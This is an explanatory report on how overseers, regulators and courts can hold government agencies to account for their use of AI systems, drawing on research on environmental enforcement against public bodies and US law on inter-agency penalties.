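# Who oversees government agencies that use autonomous AI on citizens

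## What agencies do with AI, and who is meant to check them

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, whose tax return to audit, and which factory to inspect first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine-learning tools, which learn patterns from past data, to flag suspicious filings and signs of insider trading. The Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with software that chooses which facilities to inspect. Both examples come from *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure.

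The law still binds an agency that hands work to software. In most democracies the agency must give reasons for a decision that matters to someone, and it must treat people equally. Ensuring this is the job of an overseer, meaning any body tasked with checking whether a public agency obeys the rules that bind it. Unlike a company's regulator, an agency's overseer belongs to the same state as the body it checks. It may share the agency's minister, budget or lawyers, and it is sometimes an official on the agency's own payroll. Whether such a body can make an agency obey is an old question in public administration. The question has returned with AI, because some agencies now let software take a citizen's case through several steps without anyone approving each one.

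### Three kinds of system

"AI" is too loose a term for this subject. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes. It separates systems only where the difference affects what people can do about them, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic behind it. In hand-coded systems, the simplest class, programmers write every rule and no machine learning is involved. The benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California belong to this class, and their failures typically came from wrongly coded rules. Even a correct and legible rule can do harm. For example, a program that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women who took maternity leave.

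The other four classes reduce, for most purposes of oversight, to three kinds of system: the scoring model, the general-purpose chatbot and the agent.

Scoring models rank cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to rate families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a family a weight, adds up the weighted facts and turns the total into a probability. The weights come from the county's historical child welfare records, so the model can repeat past inequalities, but an auditor can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. Rystrøm and colleagues call such a model a glass box. Other scoring models, such as deep neural networks, are black boxes. Even experts cannot follow their learned logic, so an auditor has to feed in test cases and examine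 the results. Both kinds of model produce a score, and a person still has to decide what to do about it.

A general-purpose chatbot produces text. An outside company trains the underlying model on a broad task, such as predicting the next word, and an agency then adapts it to its own work, for instance to summarise files or draft letters for an official to read. In the best-known public failure, New York City's MyCity chatbot, built to help business owners with local rules, wrongly told some of them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues blame the city for applying a general model to local law without checking enough of its answers. A caseworker who relies on a chatbot also risks being misled. The text can be fluent even when it is wrong, and if the caseworker asks the chatbot to justify an answer, the justification may have little to do with how the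 model arrived at it. Chatbots are also hard to audit because the training data and the model's design belong to the vendor, not the agency under audit.

An AI agent pursues a goal through several actions, such as querying databases or sending notices, without a person approving each step. Developers usually make one by connecting a general-purpose model to other software, so that it can act on what it finds. Estonia's Bürokratt, for example, began as a hand-coded chatbot, and the state is now rebuilding it around a language model that can fetch information from public databases when a citizen's question calls for it. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to direct the agents of other Estonian agencies. Overseers have to check an agent's whole course of action as well as its individual outputs, so agents are harder to oversee than systems that only produce scores or drafts.

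### Agents at work on citizens' cases in 2026

Governments announced many more agents in 2026 than they are known to have run. In August, more than 100 federal officials in the United Arab Emirates attended a workshop on a national plan to move half of government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October, Dubai started a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The national plan sets a target and the Dubai programme looks for candidate uses, so neither is evidence that an agent has handled anyone's case.

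The emirate of Abu Dhabi launched AutoGov in October 2025 inside TAMM, an app that gathers more than 1,000 public services. Rashid (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* that residents enter their preferences and give consent once, and AutoGov then renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments without asking again. "It just happens," said Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official in the department responsible, of car registration. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* that the app tracks when identity cards and vehicle registrations are due for renewal and can pay what residents owe, including parking fines, before they ask.

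One approval lets AutoGov take many actions. Most are harmless and probably welcome, and Al Hassan says using AutoGov is optional. But a resident who has agreed to automatic payment could pay a mistaken fine without looking at it, and would then be unlikely to contest it. Both accounts also rely heavily on what Abu Dhabi's own officials told journalists.

Ukraine's agent does less on its own but reaches many more people than a pilot would. The Ministry of Digital Transformation added it to Diia, the state mobile app, on 14 May 2026 with three functions: residence records for adults, residence records for children, and payment of traffic fines. The ministry says 3 million citizens used it in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*.

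Roman Kyslyi, the country's chief AI officer, has since described a newer function in a 24 Канал column, *От цифрового к агентивному государству* ("From the digital to the agentic state", 2026). A user types a request for their credit history. The agent checks whether the user is still entitled to a free report that year, fills in the verified tax number, passes the request to a credit bureau and returns the report as a file in the chat. If the user has already had that year's free report, the agent gives the date of the next one. Kyslyi writes that the system masks personal data before anything reaches the cloud language model, and that built-in limits block unauthorised actions. This account comes from the official whose project it is. As he describes it, the user starts the task and the agent carries out only the steps between the request and the result. In September 2026, larger tasks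 were still at the planning stage, such as working out every service a user needs when they type that they have moved to another city.

The clearest case in the United States is a pilot at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS already uses machine-learning models to flag unusual returns, which it then sorts and compares with other data for signs of fraud or identity theft. On 13 November 2026 Jim Clifford, who directs its return integrity and compliance work, told a technology summit that the agency was trying out an agent for the next stage. The agent would assemble the case and leave the decision to a human official, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). But the official would work from a file the agent had shaped, and cannot easily weigh evidence that the agent left out. Karanicolas had warned two years earlier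 that putting a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard, because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

Some deployments are hard to classify. The Kansas Department of Labor has replaced a system from the 1970s, and machines now handle "auto-adjudication" while staff take the cases that need judgment. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) presents this as part of a wider move by states to agentic AI, but hand-coded rules could also adjudicate simple unemployment claims. Without knowing which method Kansas uses, or on how many claims, outsiders can't tell how much discretion has passed to a machine.

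In the better-documented cases, the agents already in wide use carry out tasks for people who asked for or agreed to their use. The one that might help build a fraud case against someone who didn't ask for it is still being tested. There is therefore little evidence on how overseers handle agents that act against a citizen's interests, and most of what can be measured about oversight comes from older software or from rules unrelated to computers.

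### The overseers

Several bodies might check an agency, some closer to it than others. The closest is the agency's own AI officer, who answers to the agency's head. An inspector general, who audits and investigates a US agency from the inside, reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Purchasing reviewers, who vet a contract before the agency can buy a system, answer to the agency's leadership or to a central budget or buying office.

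Outside the agency, a regulator such as a data protection authority may answer to a minister, a president or a parliament, depending on the law that created it. A national audit office is separate from the executive departments it examines and usually reports to the legislature. Judges answer to higher courts on appeal and take no orders from the administration. An ombudsman, who investigates citizens' complaints about public bodies, typically reports to the legislature, which answers to voters.

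These overseers also get involved at different times. A purchasing reviewer sees a system before anyone has used it, when the agency can still back out easily but has no record of what the system does to people. The AI officer can watch it in use. Auditors and inspectors general usually come later, and a court or an ombudsman generally waits for a complaint. Legislators step in whenever a subject gets their attention. In July 2026, for example, officials of the Department of Veterans Affairs assured lawmakers that AI would not replace the people who process veterans' claims. Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some of the department's employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). She was relying on the word of staff, which is often how a legislature first hears of a fault.

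### What an overseer needs

Whether these bodies can make an agency obey depends largely on five things: access, skill, the power to stop a system, the power to impose a sanction, and protection. Few overseers have all five. One may rely on another for what it lacks, as when an auditor with no power over a system takes its findings to a legislature that can cut the funding, but the result then depends on whether the second body cares enough to act.

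An overseer first needs access to the system and its records. For a scoring model, this means the weights, the training data and past scores. For a chatbot it includes the vendor's tests, and for an agent, a log of each step. Access is not enough if the records are poor. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found the IRS's performance data on its taxpayer chatbots unreliable, so the IRS itself could not tell whether they were working well. Sometimes the record does not exist. In September, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks.

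An overseer also needs people with the skill to judge what they find. Someone with basic statistics can read the weights of the Allegheny model, but testing a black box takes more skill. Even a capable overseer lacks good ways to test AI agents. Rystrøm and colleagues know of no evaluation that accurately captures how well agents do administrative tasks. Part of the problem is that government policies, as Karanicolas points out, ask for AI that is "fair", "safe" and "explainable" without defining those words in a way anybody could test.

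An overseer with access and skill can produce a finding, but the agency can ignore it. For this reason, Karanicolas worries that a broad focus on transparency will crowd out accountability. Power to stop means the authority to order an agency to suspend a system, rather than only recommend it. Without that power, an overseer depends on the agency's willingness to switch off a system it has paid for and perhaps promoted publicly.

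The fourth requirement is a penalty that can change an agency's behaviour. A fine on a company hurts its owners, but a fine on an agency moves public money between accounts, and the official who chose the system may lose nothing. The penalty therefore has to affect a person or a budget that the agency's leaders care about, through a dismissal, a cancelled contract or bad press.

Last, an overseer needs protection from the people it checks. An AI officer may have to tell the head of the agency to shut down a favourite project, even though the head controls the officer's job. Removal protection, a legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes, guards against dismissal, the crudest form of retaliation. But a government can still cut the overseer's budget, leave the post empty or appoint someone who will not scrutinise the agency closely.

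## Environmental enforcement against public bodies, and why it is weaker

Pollution law gives the best-measured record of one public body trying to make another obey. A city's power plant and a company's power plant do the same work under the same limits, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records which plants broke the rules and how regulators responded. Before most of these records existed, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal (1977) asked in *Can the government regulate itself?* what happens to a policy when its success "requires that one government agency modify the behavior of another". They doubted that such a policy would succeed even when the agencies were efficient, responsive and open to change.

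Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, groups the reasons public bodies are harder to regulate into four obstacles. First, regulators have less financial leverage over them. A health department can threaten a private hospital with the loss of federal insurance payments, but veterans' hospitals get their budget directly from Congress and can ignore the threat. Second, public bodies have goals that compete with the rule. The Boston Housing Authority defended its very poor record on housing-code violations by saying it had to keep rents low. Third, regulators lack control over the agencies they regulate. The office meant to improve other agencies' hiring had no say over their budgets, staff or structure. Fourth, an agency under pressure can look for allies elsewhere in government. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and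 widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

Koppell found these observations plausible but thought they proved little, because all the examples came from public bodies and would equally support the view that government cannot regulate anyone. Regulators of private companies have trouble too. Officials rarely cut off a hospital's funds because doing so hurts patients, and the Federal Aviation Administration has long had to weigh airline safety against promoting the airlines' business. Koppell's pilot study coded published case studies by features such as enforcement tools and the role of the courts. It found no dramatic differences between public and private cases, though the culture of the regulatory relationship and the involvement of judges seemed to differ. The sample was small, and Koppell admitted that the coding was subjective.

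In the first broad counts, public bodies did worse than private ones on water pollution but better on drinking water. Davies and Probst (2001) gathered these counts in *Regulating Government* from EPA data for the 1998 fiscal year. The Clean Water Act limits what a facility may discharge into rivers and lakes. Dividing their counts of serious violators of the Act by their counts of permits gives a rate of about 34% for large facilities owned by local governments and 29% for large private ones. Among small facilities, the rates are 26% and 11%. But most of the public facilities are sewage works and most of the private ones are not, so these figures don't separate the effect of ownership from that of plant type. In drinking water, 13% of private community systems were in serious violation, compared with 10% of those owned by local government. Davies and Probst attribute much of that difference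 to size, since public water systems tend to be larger and can afford more expertise.

### Why an agency might break a rule that a firm would keep

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, supplied both a theory and a comparison of like with like. The theory concerns two decisions. The managers of a facility decide whether to comply with a rule, and the regulator decides whether to punish them if they don't. Konisky and Teodoro explain the reasoning in words, but it is easy to write down as two inequalities. Managers comply if

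*direct cost + political cost < (chance of a penalty × chance it survives appeal × size of the penalty) + loss of reputation*

A filter or a laboratory test costs the same for every utility, but finding the money is politically harder for a public one. A private utility can usually raise its prices or apply to a price regulator for permission to do so. The head of a city water department has to persuade elected officials to charge voters more or take the money from something else.

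The regulator punishes a violation if

*harm of tolerating it > cost of acting + (chance of being overturned × harm of tolerating it)*

The last term is there because a regulator who loses on appeal has paid for the case and still has the violation.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much these two conditions can matter. Suppose a firm and an agency each need a $100,000 filter. Each faces a 50% chance of a $300,000 fine for going without it, and each would lose $10,000 worth of reputation. They differ in only two ways. The agency has a political cost of $40,000, while the firm has none. Fines on the firm survive appeal 90% of the time, while fines on the agency survive only 50% of the time.

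For the firm, violating the rule has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.9 × $300,000, plus $10,000, or $145,000. Complying costs $100,000, so the firm buys the filter. For the agency, violating the rule has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.5 × $300,000, plus $10,000, or $85,000. Complying costs $140,000, so the agency does not buy the filter. A fine of just over $200,000 would make the firm comply, but it would take a fine of more than $520,000 to make the agency comply.

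Suppose tolerating the violation does $200,000 of harm and bringing a case costs the regulator $120,000. Against the firm, the regulator also faces a 10% risk of losing $200,000, so the expected cost of acting is $140,000. That is less than the harm from tolerating the violation, so the regulator should act. Against the agency, the risk is 50% and the expected cost is $220,000, so the regulator does better to let the violation go.

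The two decisions also affect each other. If the agency's managers can work out that the regulator will not act, their chance of a penalty falls from 50% to zero, and violating the rule costs them only the $10,000 of reputation. A larger fine would not deter them, because nobody would impose it, so a legislature that responds to a disobedient agency by raising the maximum fine may not change the agency's behavior. The regulator would act if the case cost less than $100,000 in this example, or if its chance of winning the appeal were above 60%.

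The example leaves out other advantages that the theory gives public bodies. A firm that breaks the law can lose customers and investors to competitors, but a public utility has few competitors. Regulators may depend on the agency's services or sympathise with its managers. Davies and Probst noticed in several interviews that federal officials spoke of other agencies as "we" rather than "they". Case evidence suggests that appeals to politicians work. In the most famous case, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, won an exemption from Congress for a dam after losing in court.

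### What the pollution records show

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on services that both public bodies and companies provide. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed all 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Of these utilities, 480 were private and almost all the rest were public.

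The regressions controlled for the facility's size, its past violations, past action by regulators, and the surrounding county's poverty, unemployment and racial make-up, all of which might otherwise explain a difference. They also used fixed effects for states and years, which give each state and each year its own baseline, so a strict state with many private plants could not create a false gap between public and private facilities.

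The table shows both relative and absolute differences because they give rather different impressions. The differences are for an otherwise average facility in a typical state.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Absolute difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act: any noncompliance in a year | 9% more likely | about 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Clean Air Act: high-priority violation | 20% more likely | about 1 percentage point | Yes |
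| Drinking water: health violations | 14% more | 0.02 a year per utility | Yes |
| Drinking water: monitoring violations | 29% more | 0.18 a year per utility | Yes |
| Clean Air Act violators: any sanction | 1% less likely | under half a percentage point | No |
| Clean Air Act violators: a fine | 20% less likely | about 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Drinking water violators: formal enforcement | 3% less likely, as reported | about 3 percentage points | No |

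Health violations, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, are rare everywhere, and the extra 0.02 a year amounts to one more per utility every fifty years. The monitoring result is bigger, at about one extra violation every five or six years, and Konisky and Teodoro think it is the better test of management. A river may be dirty for reasons beyond a manager's control, but failing to take a water sample on time is usually the utility's own fault. Their policy brief, Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, gives only the percentages, so a reader who saw "20% more likely to have committed high-priority violations" could easily imagine a difference larger than one percentage point.

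The evidence on enforcement is thinner than the evidence on compliance, and only the result for fines is statistically significant. In the air-pollution data, a "sanction" can be a warning, notice, order or fine, and regulators sanctioned public and private violators at almost the same rate. So they don't seem to have ignored public polluters, but they were less likely to fine them. This fits the theory loosely, but the theory assumes that regulators either punish or tolerate a violation, and in practice they have many options in between.

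If ownership made no difference, a gap as large as the one Konisky and Teodoro found for drinking water would turn up by chance about 18% of the time. They still treat it as support for their argument because their data cover nearly every large utility, not just a sample. This is not very convincing, because by their own account significance in such data measures how well a pattern stands out from random events, and this one does not stand out well. The data include only 480 private utilities, which may be too few for the gap to stand out.

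There are other reasons for caution. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air-pollution analysis to every type of large facility, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities, which is reasonable, since a city incinerator has little in common with an aluminium smelter. But the air-pollution finding therefore rests on power plants and hospitals. A conference version of the paper, Konisky and Teodoro (2014), also covered the federal law on hazardous waste and reported evidence consistent with the theory across all three laws. The published article leaves hazardous waste out and lists it as a subject for future research. The reason may be mundane, such as poor data, but it would be useful to know the result of that third test.

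The largest gap is that the data can't fully test the theory. Nobody measured the political consequences of installing a filter, or how often agencies win their appeals. The records show that public facilities violate the rules somewhat more than private ones and pay fines somewhat less. The theory predicts both, but so would some less political explanations. For example, public hospitals may have older buildings or poorer patients than the county averages reveal. Konisky and Teodoro ask for case studies of how regulators think about public and private facilities, because most earlier work dealt only with federal agencies regulating each other.

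### The dispute over drinking water

An earlier study of drinking-water records reached a different conclusion from Konisky and Teodoro's. In *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, Wallsten and Kosec (2008) examined every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that ownership does not generally affect compliance. Konisky and Teodoro replied in a footnote that the earlier results do show several differences between public and private systems, and that the two studies broadly agree after allowing for differences of method.

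The largest later study, Fu, Liu and Swallow's *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), complicates both accounts. It followed 317,587 water systems from 1988 to 2017. Publicly owned systems had more health-related violations, as Konisky and Teodoro would expect, but fewer monitoring and reporting violations. The second finding is the opposite of the earlier result for those violations, which were supposed to be the better test of management. With controls for the municipality and the year, a public system had about 0.004 more health-related violations a year than a private one and about 0.1 fewer monitoring violations, so it had fewer violations in total.

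Size probably explains much of the conflict. Konisky and Teodoro left out every utility serving fewer than 10,000 people, whereas most of the systems in the later study are tiny, and the private ones include campsites, petrol stations and coffee shops with their own wells. When Fu and colleagues looked only at community systems, which serve the same people all year, the overall pattern held, but not for large public systems. Their estimates for public ownership and for large public systems (those serving more than 50,000 people) add up to about 0.18 more monitoring violations a year than at large private systems, almost exactly the figure Konisky and Teodoro found. The match may be partly luck, as the size limits and years differ and there were only 184 large private systems in the dataset. Still, it suggests that the two studies cover different parts of the same industry, and that the theory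 fits large public utilities better than small ones.

Fu and colleagues also suspect that some operators of private systems skip tests when they expect contamination. A missed sample counts as a violation, but states issued administrative orders for about 4% of monitoring violations, compared with 9% of violations of contaminant limits. If the operator never submits the sample, the more serious violation may never appear in the records. Fu and colleagues found many private systems that had missed a sample and never sent it in, though they could not confirm the motive. They do not conclude that public water is less safe, since some of the private systems' health violations may have gone undetected.

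A study of 17,900 community systems from 1982 to 2015, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found private ownership "significantly associated with higher compliance". *Is your facility's drinking water safe?* (Crandall, 2018) reports this finding and a further analysis from the National Association of Water Companies, which has an obvious interest in the answer. All of these studies share a weakness in the data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US national audit office, found that the federal database of water systems contains inaccurate ownership labels. The EPA had not told states how to define the types of ownership and did not check what they entered. Random mistakes in the labels would tend to hide a real difference between public and private systems, but nobody knows whether the mistakes are random.

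The compliance gap between public and private operators looks real but small for power plants, hospitals and large water utilities. For small water systems, it is doubtful or reversed, depending on which violations are counted. Only one good result supports the claim that regulators are more lenient when fining public bodies.

### Changing the calculation

Teodoro and Konisky suggest subsidising compliance, which spares managers the political fight over money. Stronger leadership in the public bodies being regulated could make managers more willing to have that fight, and new incentives for regulators could make it easier for them to act. Privatisation would remove the public agency altogether, but Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that it can bring a loss of accountability, and said that "it's not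 the only solution".

Money may not be enough either. Davies and Probst studied the clean-up of America's old nuclear weapons sites and thought the Department of Energy's main problems there were management, staffing and accountability. They thought extra funds would help somewhat but were unlikely to get the work done.

Penalties could also fall on the people in charge. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (2025) finds that a system for holding the executives of state-owned companies to account reduced both the likelihood and the number of environmental violations. The effect was significant only at companies where the largest shareholder had a relatively small stake. This gives some support to penalising officials instead of budgets, and suggests that such rules do most where existing oversight is weak. But the finding may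 not carry over to a body such as a tax agency, which has no shareholders and sells nothing.

### Which parts of the theory apply to AI

Konisky and Teodoro say the same problem should arise with privacy and workplace discrimination, but they tested only pollution. Determining whether the theory holds for rules on AI requires checking each of its premises.

The premise about fines largely applies to agencies that use AI, since a fine on an agency is public money whatever the offence. A claimant who dislikes a scoring model also can't take the claim to a rival agency. Compliance is politically difficult here too. Testing a model requires skilled staff more than concrete and pipes, but the agency still has to get the money from politicians, and it may have to admit that a system will save less than it promised.

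Political allies could be an even bigger obstacle with AI than with pollution, because no government sets a target for more sulphur dioxide, but the United Arab Emirates has set one for AI agents. An overseer who wants to suspend a system that counts towards such a target faces opposition from both the agency and the leaders who announced the target. In the model's terms, the overseer's decision is more likely to be overturned, and the overseer can foresee this.

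The theory's assumption that the regulator has complete information about who is complying also fits AI badly. It was already optimistic for drinking water, as the missing samples show, but a contaminant at least has a legal limit and a laboratory can measure it. Rules for AI often lack a measurable standard, as Karanicolas complained, and an overseer may not even know that a system exists. This probably lowers the chance of a penalty for both public and private bodies, but the effect on the gap between them is unclear.

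The drinking-water records point to a risk for AI oversight. Suppose an agency must write an impact assessment, a study of an AI system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Skipping the assessment is like missing a water sample, while doing it properly and finding that the system wrongly flags disabled claimants is like finding lead. If overseers treat a missing assessment as a paperwork problem but a documented harm as a scandal, managers have a reason not to look. Fu and colleagues suspected private water operators of avoiding tests for this reason. Public systems reported better on average, so agencies will not necessarily do the same, but the penalty for not testing should be at least as severe as the penalty for a bad result.

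The theory also assumes that public and private bodies provide identical services, which made it possible to test. A public hospital and a private one can use the same diagnostic software, so researchers could compare them. But no company audits income tax or decides asylum claims, and some AI rules, such as the US government's internal instructions to its agencies, don't bind private companies. Much of the state's most consequential use of AI will never have a private equivalent, so researchers will need other comparisons, such as how the same agency behaves before and after a rule changes.

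An AI overseer may have an easier job than the EPA in one respect, because it can suspend a piece of software without stopping an agency's work if the agency can do that work another way. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business for breaking environmental rules, and nobody can close a town's only waterworks. But officials can pick tax returns for audit by hand, more slowly, while someone fixes the model. The threat of suspension is therefore more credible than it is against a polluter, but only while the agency keeps the staff and older procedures it needs to work without the software. Once those are gone, switching off software that handles payments means stopping the payments, and the overseer has much the same problem as the EPA has with the waterworks.

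## The legal limits on one agency enforcing against another

The EPA can sue a company that pollutes a river, but it cannot sue the Air Force for doing the same, because the Justice Department holds that one part of the federal executive may not sue another. So some of the leniency toward federal polluters that Konisky and Teodoro looked for is built into the law, whatever the regulator wants.

### From a warning letter to the White House

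The EPA usually learns of a federal facility's violation from an inspection or the facility's own reports. For a minor violation, it may send only a warning letter, according to EPA's *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities*. A notice of violation goes further and generally requires the facility to fix the problem. The EPA's next options depend on which law the facility broke.

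Under the Clean Water Act and the laws on toxic substances, pesticides and chemical emergency planning, the EPA generally can't fine a federal facility or order it to do anything. Instead, it sends a notice like a complaint against a company, but without a penalty, and asks the facility to negotiate. If the talks succeed, both sides sign a compliance agreement that lists steps to take. EPA's *Federal Facilities FY 2022 Annual Results* describes one that the US Fish and Wildlife Service signed after a fish hatchery in Arizona discharged too much phosphorus.

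The laws on hazardous waste, drinking water and air pollution give the EPA more ways to enforce against another federal agency. It can negotiate a settlement, issue a compliance order, or file a complaint that proposes a fine. The other agency then has 30 days to answer and can ask for a hearing before one of the EPA's administrative law judges. In hazardous-waste cases, no order becomes final until the other agency has had a chance to confer with the head of the EPA, according to the EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table*.

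If the two agencies still disagree, Executive Order 12088 (1978) requires the head of the EPA to try to resolve the dispute and, if that fails, to ask the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to resolve it. EPA's *Select Executive Orders on Environmental Compliance Requirements for Federal Facilities* explains that this procedure doesn't replace other enforcement. OMB is a sensible choice because many of these disputes are about money, but it may be reluctant to side with the regulator because its work includes holding down agency budgets.

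Federal agencies are sometimes fined. In 2022 the Air Force agreed to pay $206,811 for mismanaging more than 55,000 pounds of hazardous waste, which it had stored without a permit at a remote station in Alaska. It then failed to comply fully with the settlement. The EPA could have asked a court for help if the violator had been a company, but it sent the Air Force a notice of violation, one of its weaker enforcement measures. The notice led the Air Force to submit the missing plan for closing its waste tank.

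### Why one agency may not sue another

The Justice Department set out its view of when one agency can fine another in a dispute between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Air Force. In 1988 the commission, which licenses nuclear material, proposed to fine the Air Force $102,500 for failing to properly report a leak of radioactive material at a base in Ohio. The Air Force objected that the commission could not impose a fine before the President had reviewed the dispute, and could not collect one in court.

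In the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989), William Barr, then an assistant attorney general, concluded that the commission could fine another federal agency, provided the President kept the opportunity to review the fine. But he concluded that a lawsuit to collect it would raise serious constitutional problems, because federal courts decide only genuine disputes between opposing parties and the executive branch can't be on both sides of one. In any case, only the Attorney General could sue for the money, and could choose not to. Barr applied this reasoning even to agencies whose heads the President could not freely dismiss.

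This is the executive's own reading of the Constitution, and the case law is less clear. The Supreme Court has decided several cases with federal officials on both sides, most famously the special prosecutor's demand for President Nixon's tapes in 1974. Barr answered that one side in each case was really a private party, such as a railroad, or Nixon in a private capacity. This argument is more convincing for the railroads than for Nixon, who was claiming a President's privilege. There is still a reasonable case for the department's view, since it leaves one elected person answerable for both agencies. But it also means that a regulator can win a serious dispute only if the President, or someone acting for the President, allows it.

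For some years the Justice Department opposed administrative orders by one agency against another, as well as lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* (1990) described the EPA as "largely confined to jawboning", or persuasion. The Justice Department's position had eased by 1997, when the EPA and the Defense Department asked whether the EPA could fine agencies under the Clean Air Act. The Justice Department said yes in *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997), because Congress had expressly included federal agencies among the "persons" the EPA could punish. In 1994 it had told the housing department not to bring enforcement proceedings against other agencies under the Fair Housing Act, because that law had no such express provision.

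The same test would presumably apply to AI. If Congress wanted a regulator to have the power to fine federal agencies for misusing AI, it would have to say so explicitly in the law. A rule for anyone who "deploys" a high-risk system might bind the agencies without giving the regulator any means of punishing them.

### Sovereign immunity and the two kinds of fine

A state is not part of the federal executive, so when it sues a federal agency, the federal government is not on both sides of the case. The state still faces sovereign immunity, the rule that a government cannot be sued or fined unless it has consented by law.

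Ohio faced this rule after it sued the Department of Energy in 1986 over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald. The two sides settled almost everything, including how much the department would owe if it was found liable for fines. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* gives the sum at stake as $250,000. The Supreme Court only had to decide whether Congress had consented to such fines.

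Justice David Souter's opinion for the Court, which FindLaw reproduces, separates coercive fines, which grow until an agency obeys a court order, from punitive fines, which penalise past violations. The department accepted that it could face coercive fines, but the Court ruled in 1992 that Congress had not consented clearly enough to punitive ones under either the Clean Water Act or the hazardous-waste law. Ohio argued that federal facilities would not comply without the threat of punishment. Souter replied that coercive fines, once running, "can be every dollar as onerous as their punitive counterparts".

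That is true only once a court has issued an order. If an agency runs a plant for three years without a required filter and installs one the day before a court's deadline, it owes nothing for the three years, so a manager who is short of money does best to wait.

Congress changed the hazardous-waste law within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 6 October 1992, waived federal immunity from fines for past violations, including isolated ones. The Act did not specify who would pay, which may matter as much as the size of the fine. A congressional report had suggested that when an agency contested a fine, the money could come from the Judgment Fund, a central fund for claims against the government. Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing Legislation Waiving Federal Immunity*, objected that this would remove the pressure on agencies and turn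 the law into "a revenue sharing program". He directed agencies to pay from their own budgets unless the law required otherwise.

The Act did not expose agencies to criminal prosecution. According to the conference report on the EPA's website, their employees can be prosecuted but are not personally liable for civil fines over their official acts.

Congress has never given a general consent, so an agency's exposure depends on what it pollutes:

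| Law | Can the EPA fine a federal facility? | Can a state fine it for past violations? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Yes | Yes, since 1992 |
| Drinking water | Yes | Yes, since 1996 |
| Clean Air Act | Yes | Appeals courts disagree |
| Clean Water Act | No | No |

*Citizen Suits Against the Federal Government and Tribes* explains that Congress never amended the Clean Water Act in response to the Ohio case. States can still get injunctions under the Act. The limit on fines remained in force in April 2026, when PolicyRisk's *Federal facilities pollution control* (2026) summarised the section.

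### Whether fines changed behaviour

The different treatment of waste and water makes a rough experiment possible. FedCenter's *Feds Still Improving* reports that 44% of the federal hazardous-waste facilities inspected in 1993 were free of the most serious violations, rising to 88% by 1998 and about 90% by 25 years after the Act passed. Clean Water Act compliance at federal facilities fell from 94% in 1993 to 52% in 2001, according to an EPA report quoted in Siegel's (2004) *Report on federal facilities environmental compliance*. The same report shows hazardous-waste compliance rising from 55% in 1993 to 94% in 2002, which is the same trend as in FedCenter's figures but from a higher starting point.

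This evidence for fines has several weaknesses. The hazardous-waste figures begin the year after Congress passed the Act, so they don't show what compliance was like before it. The water figures are weaker still, because states could not impose punitive fines under the Clean Water Act in 1993 either, when compliance was 94%, so the lack of fines can't by itself explain the fall. Lunney (2000) reported in *Federal agencies comply with most enviro laws* that the EPA had started to count more kinds of water violation, so part of the fall may only reflect the change in counting. Increased funding may also explain the progress on waste, since Bush said that his administration had tripled funds for clean-up and compliance at federal facilities since 1989. Between the 2018 and 2022 fiscal years, the rate of serious Clean Water Act noncompliance at federal facilities fell by 64%, which the EPA attributes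 to outreach, support and compliance agreements.

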